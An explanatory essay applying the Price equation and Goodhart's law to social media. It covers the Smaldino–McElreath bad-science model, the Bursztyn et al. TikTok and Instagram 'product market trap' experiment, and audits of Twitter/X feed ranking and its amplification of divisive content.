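If ξ is noise unrelated to the goal, the covariance on the right is zero and the goal improves, though by less than the measure does. The goal gets worse only if that covariance is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance of G. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls one case "benign" because the goal rises without limit even as its correlation with the measure goes to zero. So Goodhart's law is a good reason to recheck a measure after people start competing on it, but it isn't evidence of harm.

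Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) metric probably caused harm through both terms of the Price equation. Posts that drew angry comments gained share (selection), and publishers rewrote their posts to draw more angry comments (transmission). Small A/B tests mostly miss the transmission effect.

Stronger selection can also produce worse results. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) models organisms whose success depends partly on chance. Moderate limits on who reproduces preserve the best genotypes, but limits that are too strict favour individuals that were merely lucky. Something similar could happen to a firm that tests a hundred small changes and keeps only the one that scores highest, because the highest of a hundred noisy scores depends heavily on chance.

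### A model in which nobody cheats

Scientific research is a useful comparison because its goal, true findings, is fairly clear. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) built a computer model of 100 laboratories to see whether rewarding publications would make methods worse even if no lab ever cheated or changed its methods to get ahead.

Each lab has an effort level e, from 1 to 100, which measures how careful it is. Effort takes time, so a lab starts a new study in any time step with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. Effort also makes false positives less likely. If a lab has probability W of getting a positive result when a hypothesis is true, it has probability W/(1 + (1 − W)e) of getting one when the hypothesis is false. One hypothesis in ten is true, W starts at 0.8, and journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. These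 assumptions give the following figures for three labs that do no replications.

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | True papers | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 88% |

All the labs start with an effort level of 75. After each time step, the model draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the one with the most credit for its papers founds a new lab, which inherits its methods with occasional small random changes. Over a million steps, effort fell and false findings became much more common.

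Smaldino and McElreath then tried replication as a defence. A lab whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit that a new paper earned. Effort fell more slowly, but it still fell to its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. Some careless labs always escaped a failed replication, and these had the most credit, so they founded the new labs. This held even if careless labs did worse on average than careful ones.

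The careless labs in the table also publish more *true* papers, because in the model they detect true effects as well as careful labs do. Real careless labs would presumably miss more. As with the three feeds, average quality falls while a total rises, in this case the number of true papers. The harm arises because readers can't tell which 8 of the 68 papers to believe.

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent rebuild of the model from its written description. The main result held, but the original code had an error that stopped labs' replication rates from affecting their success. In the corrected version, labs turn almost entirely to replicating each other's work after about 730,000 steps, because replications are easy to publish. They then return to careless new research, and the false-positive rate still ends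 near 67%, the value for the lowest possible effort.

The evidence from real science is thinner. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. For small effects, power averaged 0.24 and showed no trend over about five decades, despite repeated appeals for larger studies. This fits the idea that incentives influence researchers more than appeals do. But the reviews support the model only weakly, because it predicts that methods get worse and the reviews show them staying equally bad. The model also leaves out people who care about the goal. When Braganza added agents with some motivation of their own to serve the goal, they limited the drift towards the measure, though competition could still keep them from acting fully on that motivation.

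### When competition serves people

Smaldino and McElreath remark that science has no "invisible hand" to turn self-interest into a good collective result. Markets often seem to have one, and an older argument about selection helps explain when. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that a market selects firms by the profits they actually make, whatever reasoning or luck produced them. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveller planned anything. Similarly, if wages rise, firms that happen to use less labour will survive more often, even if no firm changes its workforce.

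In Price's terms, this is an argument about w, and it doesn't establish that z also rises. That depends on whether profitable designs are also valuable, which is likely when buyers can judge quality, bear any harm themselves and can leave. Running shoes meet all three conditions. A runner finds out within a week whether they hurt, gets the blisters herself if they do, and can buy another brand next time. A loud motorcycle exhaust fails the second condition, because the buyer enjoys the noise but the neighbours don't. Research fails the first, because reviewers can rarely spot a false positive. Feeds partly meet the conditions. Users notice a crash at once but may take months to notice lost sleep, some of the harm falls on other people, and anyone who leaves an app also leaves the friends who stay on it.

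In Alchian's account, a firm survives if it makes a profit, even if it could make more. He compares this to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. A firm can therefore keep a less addictive design as long as it makes money, and how much less addictive the design can be depends on how hard its rivals compete. This may be why there is better evidence that platforms lose users' time when they refuse addictive designs than that they fail.

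He also warns against reading too much into survival. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stopped when its players were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. An app that has lasted ten years may also have been lucky, and we can't tell without knowing how many others started.

### What the equation can't do

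The Price equation follows from definitions alone, so it is always true and predicts nothing by itself. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that a child learning football needs exactly this information. He has a point, because an investigator can use the equation to decide which numbers to collect. But it doesn't explain why the numbers are what they are. If the video feed in the example grew because its owner had the largest advertising budget, the covariance would still be −0.364, and a better feed with the same budget might have grown just as fast. Only an experiment, or something close to one, can show whether the budget caused the growth.

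A forecast needs a further assumption about how the covariance will change. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* shows formally that the average depends on the covariance, which depends on other features of the population, and so on without end. Soubki and colleagues likewise describe their use of the equation as accounting rather than forecasting.

The forecast for the three feeds depends on whether their growth factors stay the same. If they do, and the designs don't change, the average value falls from 6.09 to 5.75 in the next period, and to about 3.6 after ten periods in all, when the video feed has 83% of use. If instead many users tire of the video feed after one period and its growth factor drops from 1.5 to 0.9, the covariance turns positive and the average rises to 6.16. Both forecasts start from the same data, so choosing between them requires evidence about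 why people use the video feed and how long they stay.

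## Measuring whether people want what they use

The value scores in the example of the three feeds were invented. To get real ones, we can watch what people do or ask them what they want. A *revealed preference* is what we infer a person wants from what she does. A *stated preference* is what she says she wants when asked.

If a student spends two hours a day on TikTok, her revealed preference is for TikTok over the other things she could have done with that time. This is decent evidence about her choice at the time, given her options, but poor evidence about her wellbeing, because she may sleep badly afterwards and still open the app the next night. It also can't establish what she and other students would choose together, as in the invented class of thirty.

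We can ask people whether they want what they use, but they may describe the person they would like to be, and they face no consequences for answering wrongly. Facebook's users said they wanted more posts from friends, but their time on the app barely changed when they got them. A compromise is to ask people to choose between situations that don't exist yet, with real money depending on the answer.

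### Two values for one product

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues used this approach in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025) to measure how US college students value TikTok and Instagram.

They start with a small model. Let X be the share of other people who use a product. A person gets u(1, X) if she uses it too and u(0, X) if she doesn't, and both are measured against a world in which nobody uses it, so u(0, 0) = 0. If the product is free, a user can value it in two ways:

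- *Individual consumer surplus* is u(1, X) − u(0, X). It compares using the product with being the only one to give it up.
- *Product market surplus* is u(1, X). It compares using the product with a world in which the product doesn't exist.

Most earlier research assumed that u(0, X) is zero, which makes the two values equal. That assumption is reasonable for toothpaste. But suppose that four weeks of TikTok are worth −$10 to a student when everybody else is on it, and that four weeks of being left out are worth −$60. She would need $50 to leave while everybody else stayed, so by the usual method she benefits from TikTok, even though she would pay $10 to make it disappear.

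A person is in a *product market trap* when she uses a product because others do, though she would prefer that it did not exist. She can be trapped without being addicted or mistaken about anything, as long as being left out is worse for her than joining in.

The distinction matters for selection because people decide individually whether to join or leave a platform, so its growth depends on individual surplus. A firm can raise individual surplus by making its app better or by making life worse for people who don't have it. For example, iPhones show messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue ones, which makes it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone. In terms of Goodhart's law, product market surplus is the goal and individual surplus is the measure, which also includes the pain of being left out.

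### The campus experiment

The researchers recruited students through College Pulse, a student survey company. They studied TikTok in July 2023, and Instagram and navigation apps (Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze) in August and September. The final samples had 371 users and 336 non-users of TikTok, 235 users and 25 non-users of Instagram, and 272 users of navigation apps.

To make the answers count, they told students that a computer would draw an amount to offer for four weeks without the app. A student who had asked for less than the offer would be invited to deactivate her account and paid the full offer. A student who had asked for more would keep her account and get nothing. Her answer therefore affects whether she gets paid but not how much, so she has no reason to exaggerate. If four weeks of TikTok are worth $50 to her and she asks for $90, she misses out on an offer of $70. If she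 asks for $30, she may have to give it up for $40.

Nobody had to name a figure out of the blue. The survey asked whether a student would accept some amount, then moved up or down depending on her answer until it had placed her within a $20 range, and the analysis used the middle of that range. Students practised on an imaginary offer to give up Uber. Then users went through three valuations:

1. **Leaving alone.** How much would she need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else at her university stayed? The researchers said they would check profiles and ask for screenshots of app use.
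2. **Leaving when others are asked to leave.** How much would she need if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at her university to deactivate for money? They said that this would happen only if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students there, and that they expected 90% to comply.
3. **Deciding for everyone.** One student, drawn at random, would choose between keeping things as they were and deactivating the accounts of all participating students, including her own. The others would get just enough money to make up for it. The opening question involved no payment to her, and later ones asked how much she would give up, or would need, to have everyone leave. If she went back to the app early, the deactivation would end for everyone and she would lose her payment.

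These are the average values users put on four weeks of each product. A minus sign means they would pay to get rid of it.

| | TikTok | Instagram | Navigation apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Leaving when others are asked to leave | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Everyone on campus leaves | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |

Among TikTok users, 92% needed a payment to leave the platform by themselves, as did 86% of Instagram users. When others were asked to leave too, the shares fell to 72% and 69%. When the choice was whether everyone should leave, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred that everyone did, even without being paid.

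Non-users disliked the platforms more. On average they would pay $65 to have other students leave TikTok, and 83% of them put a negative value on it. For Instagram the figures were $39 and 56%, but these come from only 25 people, so they are very rough.

The evidence for a negative average is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The spread of answers in the paper implies a 95% confidence interval of about −$34 to −$14 for TikTok users and about −$20 to +$7 for Instagram users, so the true average for Instagram users could well be zero or slightly positive. The median Instagram user valued the platform's presence on campus at $10. A large minority of Instagram users seem to be in a trap, but it is doubtful that the typical user is.

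### Why students might not keep an agreement to quit

The table combines the TikTok averages to show what each situation is worth to a typical user over four weeks, compared with a campus where nobody uses TikTok. We calculated the −$79 from these averages. If using TikTok while others use it is worth −$24 to her, and she would need to be paid $55 to quit while they stay, then being off TikTok while they use it must be worth −$79.

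| | Others on campus use TikTok | Others on campus leave |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −$24 | $39 |
| She doesn't | −$79 | $0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each student does better by using TikTok whatever the others do, but everyone does better if nobody uses it than if everybody does. If the whole campus agreed to quit, each student would still gain by going back, so the agreement would probably need enforcement. Bursztyn and colleagues also conclude that helping people to coordinate might not be enough. They suggest that students may enjoy being among the few who still know the latest trends, or may use the app for information and care little about its social side.

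The numbers in the table are approximate. The $39 is probably too high, because students who happened to get a higher opening offer in that valuation also asked for more. In the "others leave" case, the rest of the world would still be on TikTok, so the app would not be empty. The −$79 looks plausible. Actual non-users put their loss at $65, and we would expect their loss to be somewhat smaller than $79, since the people who mind least about being left out are the most likely to stay off the app.

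### What the navigation apps show

The average value of navigation apps stayed positive when the choice covered everyone, and only 5% of respondents wanted to live in a world without them. If students had simply disliked technology companies, or clicked on whichever answer sounded virtuous, they should have voted against Google Maps too.

But the value of navigation apps still fell, from $49 to $17, even though a student who uses a map doesn't seem to harm anyone else. The drop may reflect hostility to big technology companies, a dislike of seeing other people on their phones, or how the question was asked. Whatever caused it could also have lowered the values students gave for social media. The drop was $53 for Instagram and $79 for TikTok, compared with $32 for navigation apps.

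If we assume that none of the $32 comes from being left out and add it all back, TikTok's value rises from −$24 to +$8 and Instagram's from −$6 to +$26. This correction is probably too large, because someone who dislikes seeing phones everywhere has a real preference that ought to count. Still, we can be less sure that the average value is negative than that social media differs from maps. The difference between Instagram and maps is about $21 and statistically significant, and students were randomly assigned to those two surveys.

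### The reasons users gave

The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. Each answer could fall into more than one category.

| Reason | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of missing out | 40% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 31% | 21% |
| Addiction | 33% | 11% |
| Information | 16% | 15% |
| Productivity or convenience | 6% | 8% |

One student wrote that everyone else uses Instagram, "so I feel that I will be missing out if I don't". We would expect this response in a trap. The trap explanation fits Instagram better than TikTok, which makes sense because Instagram relies more on people whom users already know.

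Another question makes the role of this fear less clear. The researchers asked Instagram users how they would feel if they alone quit. Among those who wanted a world without Instagram, 38% mentioned missing out, compared with 41% of those who wanted to keep it. The two groups may differ in how much they enjoy the app rather than in how much they would mind losing it.

### Why 60% and 33% can both be right

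Among TikTok users, 60% preferred that everyone on campus leave the platform for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Among Instagram users, fewer preferred the four-week departure (46%) than a world without the platform (57%).

Part of the explanation is probably that these are different questions. Students who give up TikTok for a month along with their fellow students can return to the videos afterward, but in a world without TikTok they would lose them for good, including the many made by strangers with no connection to the campus. Much of the pressure to stay on Instagram may come from friends at home or at other universities, and only a world without Instagram would remove it.

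The wording also changed between the two surveys. The Instagram survey described leaving as "taking a break from social media", and its decision screen stressed that an offer of $0 meant no payment. The earlier TikTok survey emphasized this less, so some students may have voted for everyone to leave because they expected to be paid.

Many of the votes against TikTok were also weak. The median valuation was −$10, the midpoint of the range from −$20 to zero. At most half of users can be below that range, and 60% were below zero, so at least a tenth must be in it. These users would choose to have everyone leave TikTok if it cost them nothing, but they wouldn't pay $20 for it. A small change in wording or mood could reverse their preference.

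A third question asked users to rank three possibilities: everyone at their university quits, only they quit, or nobody quits. "Everyone quits" was the first choice of 40% of TikTok users and 49% of Instagram users. Across the three questions, between a third and three-fifths of the TikTok users in the sample, and about half of the Instagram users, would rather be without the platform. These shares are less striking than the headline figures, but they are still large.

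### Self-control and habit

People can also use an app more than they want to for reasons unrelated to their friends. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a randomised experiment to measure this. They paid some people to use social media less for a while, and those people went on using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. They also let some people set limits on their own future screen time, and use fell substantially. This suggests a lack of self-control, since someone with perfect self-control would have little need for such limits.

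They then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. By that estimate, a person who spends 100 minutes a day on social media would spend about 69 if she always kept to her plans. Habit makes the problem worse, because giving in today makes it harder to resist tomorrow. The experiment measured how people responded to payments and limits, but the 31% also depends on the model's assumptions about how temptation and habit work.

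This estimate and the campus experiment deal with different problems, though many people probably have both. A timer can help with self-control but not with a trap. The estimate also doesn't mean that people want the other 69% of their use, since some of it may make sense only because everyone else is there.

There were a few signs of self-control problems in the campus experiment. Even without payment, 8% of TikTok users and 14% of Instagram users would have left while other students stayed. In an earlier draft, Bursztyn and colleagues suggested that some of these people wanted help staying away. The $55 for leaving TikTok while others stayed may therefore reflect the discomfort of breaking a habit as well as enjoyment of the app.

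### Reasons for doubt

The sample is narrow: all the participants were college students, their average age was 21, and 72% of the users were women. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. The researchers also asked the Instagram users who refused about a world without Instagram, and 39% preferred one, compared with 57% of the participants. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, so selection exaggerates the effect but doesn't account for all of it. Older adults may worry less about missing out, and there is no good reason to apply the dollar figures to them.

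Four weeks is also a short time, and a student might gladly give up TikTok for a month without wanting it gone for good. The surveys took place during the summer break, when students see less of each other in person. The researchers think this may have led students to value social media more, but it may also have made them care less about losing touch with the rest of the campus.

The choices were unfamiliar, and some students found them confusing. A third of participants disagreed at least once with the researchers' summary of what their answers implied and had to answer again. Only 5% still disagreed after that. More than a third failed an attention check. The main results exclude participants who failed the check or still disagreed, but including everyone gives similar results.

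The scales also differ, since students could give a negative value when deciding for everyone but not when deciding only for themselves. To test how much this could matter, Bursztyn and colleagues assumed that every student who would leave on their own for free valued the platform at −$210, the lowest possible value. The average value for leaving on one's own then falls to $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram, still well above the values for everyone leaving.

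A bigger problem is that the campus-wide deactivation never happened. The researchers didn't recruit two-thirds of the students at any university, and they admit that the design "may come close to the boundary of deception". Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching that threshold at 45% on average, and even if it were reached, each student had only a tiny chance of deciding the outcome. The answers may therefore be closer to stated preferences than the payment scheme suggests, and students may have described an ideal campus rather than one they would give up money for.

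People clearly give idealised answers to questions like these. In the ranking question, which involved no money, 33% of TikTok users said their favourite outcome was to quit while everyone else stayed, which they could have done at any time for free. But when money was involved, 92% wanted to be paid for it. However, students who thought the campus deactivation was more likely to happen were no less negative about Instagram, which is some evidence that the low stakes didn't create the result.

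The researchers call their estimates a lower bound because even a successful deactivation would have left many people on the platforms. But the estimates may not be a lower bound, because a wider shutdown would remove more of the content as well as more of the pressure to join in. The 33% for a world without TikTok suggests that users care about the content.

Students may also object to one platform because they would rather have everybody on another. Most had accounts on several platforms, so without TikTok they would still have Instagram. People with only one of the two accounts were even more negative, but there were just six such people for TikTok and 17 for Instagram. The experiment therefore measures what each platform adds while the others remain, and we can't add the values for TikTok and Instagram to get the value of social media as a whole.

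The estimates have been fairly stable since the draft of October 2023, which had 291 TikTok users instead of 371 and gave $59 for leaving TikTok while others stay, −$28 for everyone leaving, and a 64% share with negative values. But some of the researchers now have a financial interest in the subject. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Product market traps in social media* that some of them founded Nomo, a company that encourages people to take breaks from social media together. They had registered their plans before collecting the data, so this isn't a reason to distrust the results, but it is a good reason for other researchers to repeat the experiment.

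### Repeating the measurement on another product

The method should work for any product whose value depends on who else has it. As a quick trial, the researchers asked 500 American adults about luxury brands, and 44% of those who owned one said they would prefer a world without them. That was an unpaid question, so it has all the weaknesses of a stated preference. Someone who wanted firmer evidence, say about a messaging app that everyone at a school uses, could work through this list:

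- Choose a group that contains most of the people who make the product hard to leave, and ask users how much of their network it covers.
- Make the group small enough that a joint break can really happen, such as a school year or a sports club. Then carry out at least one, so that nobody has to be misled.
- Recruit plenty of non-users. Twenty-five is too few.
- Ask people who refuse to take part at least one question about whether they want the product to exist, and use their answers to correct the result.
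- Let people practise on an unrelated product, and state on every screen who gets paid, how much, and for how long.
- Ask for all three values: leaving alone, leaving when others are asked to leave, and everyone leaving. Vary the order, because an early answer can influence a later one.
- Run the same survey on a similar product that does little harm to people without it, and compare the drop in value between leaving alone and everyone leaving.
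- Offer some users a free tool to limit their own use. If they take it and their use falls, part of the problem is self-control, and a joint decision isn't needed to fix that part.
- Report the median and the share with negative values as well as the average, with confidence intervals.
- Ask about a year as well as a month, and put the same questions to people again after a real break, when they know what it was like.

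## Measuring what a ranking system rewards

The campus experiment measured the value of whole products, but a student can be glad that an app exists and still dislike much of what it shows her. To find out whether a ranking rule selects against what people want, we have to look at which individual posts it moves up and whether users are glad to see them. Researchers outside the firm can do this with an *audit*, which compares the ranked feed with another feed.

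### The steps of an audit

1. Choose a comparison feed. The usual choice is the reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. Any difference from it is then something that ranking adds to the user's own decisions about whom to follow.
2. Collect what each person would see in both feeds at the same moment, because the news changes by the hour.
3. Label the posts. Decide beforehand what counts as angry, political or hostile, and don't tell the labellers which feed a post came from.
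4. Ask users whether they want to see posts like these. Fake accounts can help with the other steps but not with this one.
5. Estimate the difference by comparing each person's two feeds and averaging over people. If Ann's ranked feed has five angry posts out of ten and her chronological feed has four, while Ben's have one and none, then ranking adds one angry post in ten. It doesn't matter that Ann follows angrier people.

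### The Twitter audit of February 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues carried out all five steps on Twitter a few months before it became X (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). At the time, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a post for two minutes.

The researchers recruited 806 American users who followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the top posts from each person's ranked timeline while an overlay hid them, and the researchers fetched the person's chronological timeline from Twitter. Participants then judged the first ten posts from each timeline, mixed together in random order. They said what emotions the author expressed, how the post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also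 rated the author's leaning, any hostility towards a rival political group (*out-group animosity*), and how they felt about each side after reading the post.

The table gives the effect of ranking in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb in psychology, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
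| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of her own side | +0.08 |
| Wants to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

The ranked feed left readers feeling more of every emotion in the survey, contrary to one of the predictions Milli and colleagues had registered in advance. They had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, because firms test ranking rules for how well they bring users back. The results were similar when the language model GPT-4 labelled the posts, so they don't depend on readers misjudging an author's tone.

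The last two rows matter most for misalignment. Twitter's own experiments showed that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Participants also liked its posts slightly more overall, but they liked its political posts less. For political posts, people's behavior therefore conflicted with their stated preferences. In the terms of the Price equation, the covariance between what the algorithm promoted and what users said they valued was slightly positive across the whole feed and negative for politics. This evidence doesn't show that the whole feed is misaligned.

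The sample and the rating method also limit what we can conclude. Participants were crowd workers who agreed to install an extension. 53% were under 35 (against 33% of Twitter users in a national survey), and 56% were Democrats (against 43%). They rated about twenty posts one after another, whereas users normally scroll past most posts. Their ratings are stated preferences, so some participants may have claimed to want less political fighting than they enjoy.

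### A feed built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues then asked what would happen if a feed ranked posts by what users say they want. They gave each post 1 point if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want them. The ten highest-scoring posts, out of twenty or so, formed her *stated-preference feed*, with ties broken at random. Someone who said yes to six posts and was indifferent to nine others would get the six, plus four chosen at random from the nine.

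People predictably preferred this feed, since it was built from their own answers. Outcomes that weren't used in the score are more informative. Compared with Twitter's ranked feed, the new feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and out-group animosity, and more happiness.

But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side. The drop in animosity came mostly from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between the stated-preference feed and Twitter's. A firm that switched to asking people what they want might therefore give them a calmer feed that favors their own side more.

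When the researchers changed the rule to break ties in favour of posts without out-group animosity, hostile posts became much rarer and people did not see more posts from their own side. The person above would still get her six favourites, and only the choice among the nine would change.

This part of the study was exploratory and used a very small pool of posts. Twitter's algorithm had already picked about half of them for engagement. Civil posts from political opponents may have been scarce in it, and a platform with millions of posts could probably find more that people would welcome.

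### Biases in what people learn from

The psychologist William Brady and colleagues suggest that ranking by engagement would favour anger because people pay special attention to information that is prestigious, about their in-group, moral or emotional (*PRIME* for short). Software that selects whatever holds attention will therefore select such information, even if nobody programs it to. Milli and colleagues quote the Brady group's statement that "content algorithms systematically exploit human social-learning biases".

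Attention to moral information, like prestige bias, was useful before social media. Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other* explains that noticing people who break moral rules lets a community punish them and keep cooperating. On a platform, however, people can fake prestige, and a feed full of moral accusations gives a false picture of how often people behave badly and how far apart political groups are. The essay calls this mismatch between the purposes of social learning and the software "functional misalignment".

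Much of the early evidence for the theory was correlational. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites a well-known finding from Brady's group that each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets. Attempts to replicate this had mixed results, and the finding doesn't account for whom people follow. Perhaps angry posts get more retweets because people who like anger follow angry accounts.

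Milli and colleagues' audit is a better test because exploitation involves more than popularity. If the algorithm exploits a reflex, people should choose less of the content that triggers it when they stop to think. People who thought about each post did choose less angry and hostile content, but they also chose more in-group content, with a feed that leaned *more* towards their own political side. Agan and colleagues had earlier found on Facebook that ranking by stated preferences reduced in-group content when the groups were racial or religious. People may be more willing to defend a preference for their own party than for their own race, so the "I" in PRIME probably includes both reflexes that people regret and loyalties that they endorse.

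The theory also covers the people who write posts. In 2021, Brady and colleagues published evidence that likes and shares teach people to express more outrage. They followed Twitter users over time and found that those who got more approval for outrage tended to express more of it afterwards. Experiments in which the researchers controlled the feedback pointed the same way. People also adjusted to the level of outrage that was normal in their network. Users don't have to be cynical for this to happen. Someone whose angry joke about a politician gets forty likes instead of her usual three might post another the next week.

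The likes in those studies came from other people, so the learning doesn't require a ranking algorithm. But an algorithm that shows angry posts to more people will usually bring those posts more likes, which reinforces the learning. This is a transmission effect, like the one the Polish party described after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018. An audit at a single moment can't measure it, because the chronological feed contains posts by the same people, who have already learned from the ranked feed. The long-run effect of ranking on anger could therefore be larger than 0.47 standard deviations.

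### Problems with the chronological baseline

A chronological feed isn't neutral, because it rewards posting often. If a user follows a newspaper that posts forty times a day and a friend who posts once, the newspaper supplies 40 of every 41 posts. This affects how we interpret audits that compare a ranked feed with a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recorded the first hundred posts in each of X's two feeds for hundreds of American users in the summer of 2023. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one. The figures are consistent with the algorithm suppressing news, and also with the chronological feed overstating how much news people want.

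Chronological order also changes who gets attention. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models what would happen if everyone switched to chronological order. Engagement falls by 1.5 retweets per user on average, though it rises in about a third of the months in the data. The remaining engagement spreads more evenly over the prominent accounts that users already follow. Whether that is an improvement depends on which of those accounts deserved the attention. An auditor who wants a more neutral baseline could add a third feed that picks a followed account at random and then one of its recent posts, so that accounts that post more often get no advantage.

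Comparing each person's two feeds removes the influence of the accounts she already follows, but the algorithm helps determine which accounts she follows. Gauthier and colleagues could measure this effect because they had randomly assigned people to one feed or the other for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those moved to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists. Their *chronological* feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The estimated difference is 9 percentage points, but the sample for this comparison was small and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 15.

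Suppose a kind of post makes up 15% of a chronological feed, and a ranking algorithm raises its share to 20%. If users gradually follow more accounts that post it, its chronological share may rise to 18%. An auditor who then compares it with the ranked feed's 20% will report an effect of 2 points instead of 5. New accounts avoid this history, but they have to follow someone, and auditors often let the platform suggest accounts, so the platform may still influence the chronological feed.

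In some audits, the choice of accounts to follow affects a timeline's political slant more than the ranking does. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, ran 18 automated accounts on Twitter around the US midterm elections of November 2022. The politics of the accounts they followed best predicted the slant of their timelines. Ranking shifted all of their timelines slightly to the right.

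### Which findings of 2023 still hold on X

The finding on hostile content has held up fairly well, at least until late 2024. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 US presidential election. GPT-4o controlled each account, playing one of 14 invented people, such as a committed conservative or a progressive. It decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Each account visited both the ranked feed and the chronological feed every day.

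| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Relative change in ranked feed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +14% to +70% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% | +24% to +42% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14% | +9% to +20% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +16% to +32% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% | −15% to +2% |

The relative changes sound larger than the difference a user would notice. Toxic posts rose from about 4 in a hundred to a little over 5, and polarising posts from 14 to between 18 and 19. A post counted as polarising only if it set groups against each other in a moral conflict, so this measure is the closest match to Milli and colleagues' out-group animosity.

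The average for toxic posts also combines two different results, since ranking increased toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning accounts and made no clear difference for right-leaning ones. Part of this gap may come from how GPT-4o imitates a progressive user. The accounts also chose whom to follow from X's suggestions, so the baseline isn't independent of the platform. Still, tests with software accounts in 2024 and real users in 2023 produced similar results for divisive posts, and the two tests have different weaknesses.

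Evidence on abuse in general is less consistent. Duskin and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which Twitter's ranked feed had a lower rate of abusive posts than the chronological feed, yet people saw more abuse in total. This can happen if ranking keeps people reading. For example, a person would see six abusive posts if they read 200 ranked posts at a rate of 3%, but four if they read 100 chronological posts at a rate of 4%. An auditor should therefore report both the rate, which describes what the algorithm favours, and the total, which is probably closer to what harms people.

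Every study that looked for a rightward tilt in ranked feeds found one. Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the relative increase for liberal posts was much smaller. An experiment by Twitter's researchers found a similar tilt years before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership can't be the whole explanation. Conservative posts might draw more engagement, or the software might favour them in some other way, and it is hard to tell which from audits of what feeds show.

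None of these later audits measured again whether users want the political posts that the algorithm picks. Having GPT-4o play a conservative can't show this, because GPT-4o has no feed of its own. The strongest evidence that X's ranking works against what users say they want therefore still comes from data collected over two weeks in February 2023.

### X's new ranking system

All the feed audits above used data from before X rebuilt its algorithm. In 2025 the company began to use Grok, the language model made by its sister company xAI, to label, moderate and rank posts. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that on 20 January 2026 X published the code for a new system, in which a model based on Grok's design predicts engagement from a user's history without the old system's hand-made rules.

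Reading a ranking system's published code can't replace auditing its feed, because the code may omit parts that affect the ranking. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the 2025 release, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to its source. At 13 points they reached a model, list or setting that X hadn't published, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. For example, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by 0.75, but X can override that number without changing the code. The release also contained old code that the live system no longer uses, which a careless reader could mistake for current code. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, thinks the version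 with the Grok-based model is also less transparent than it first appears.

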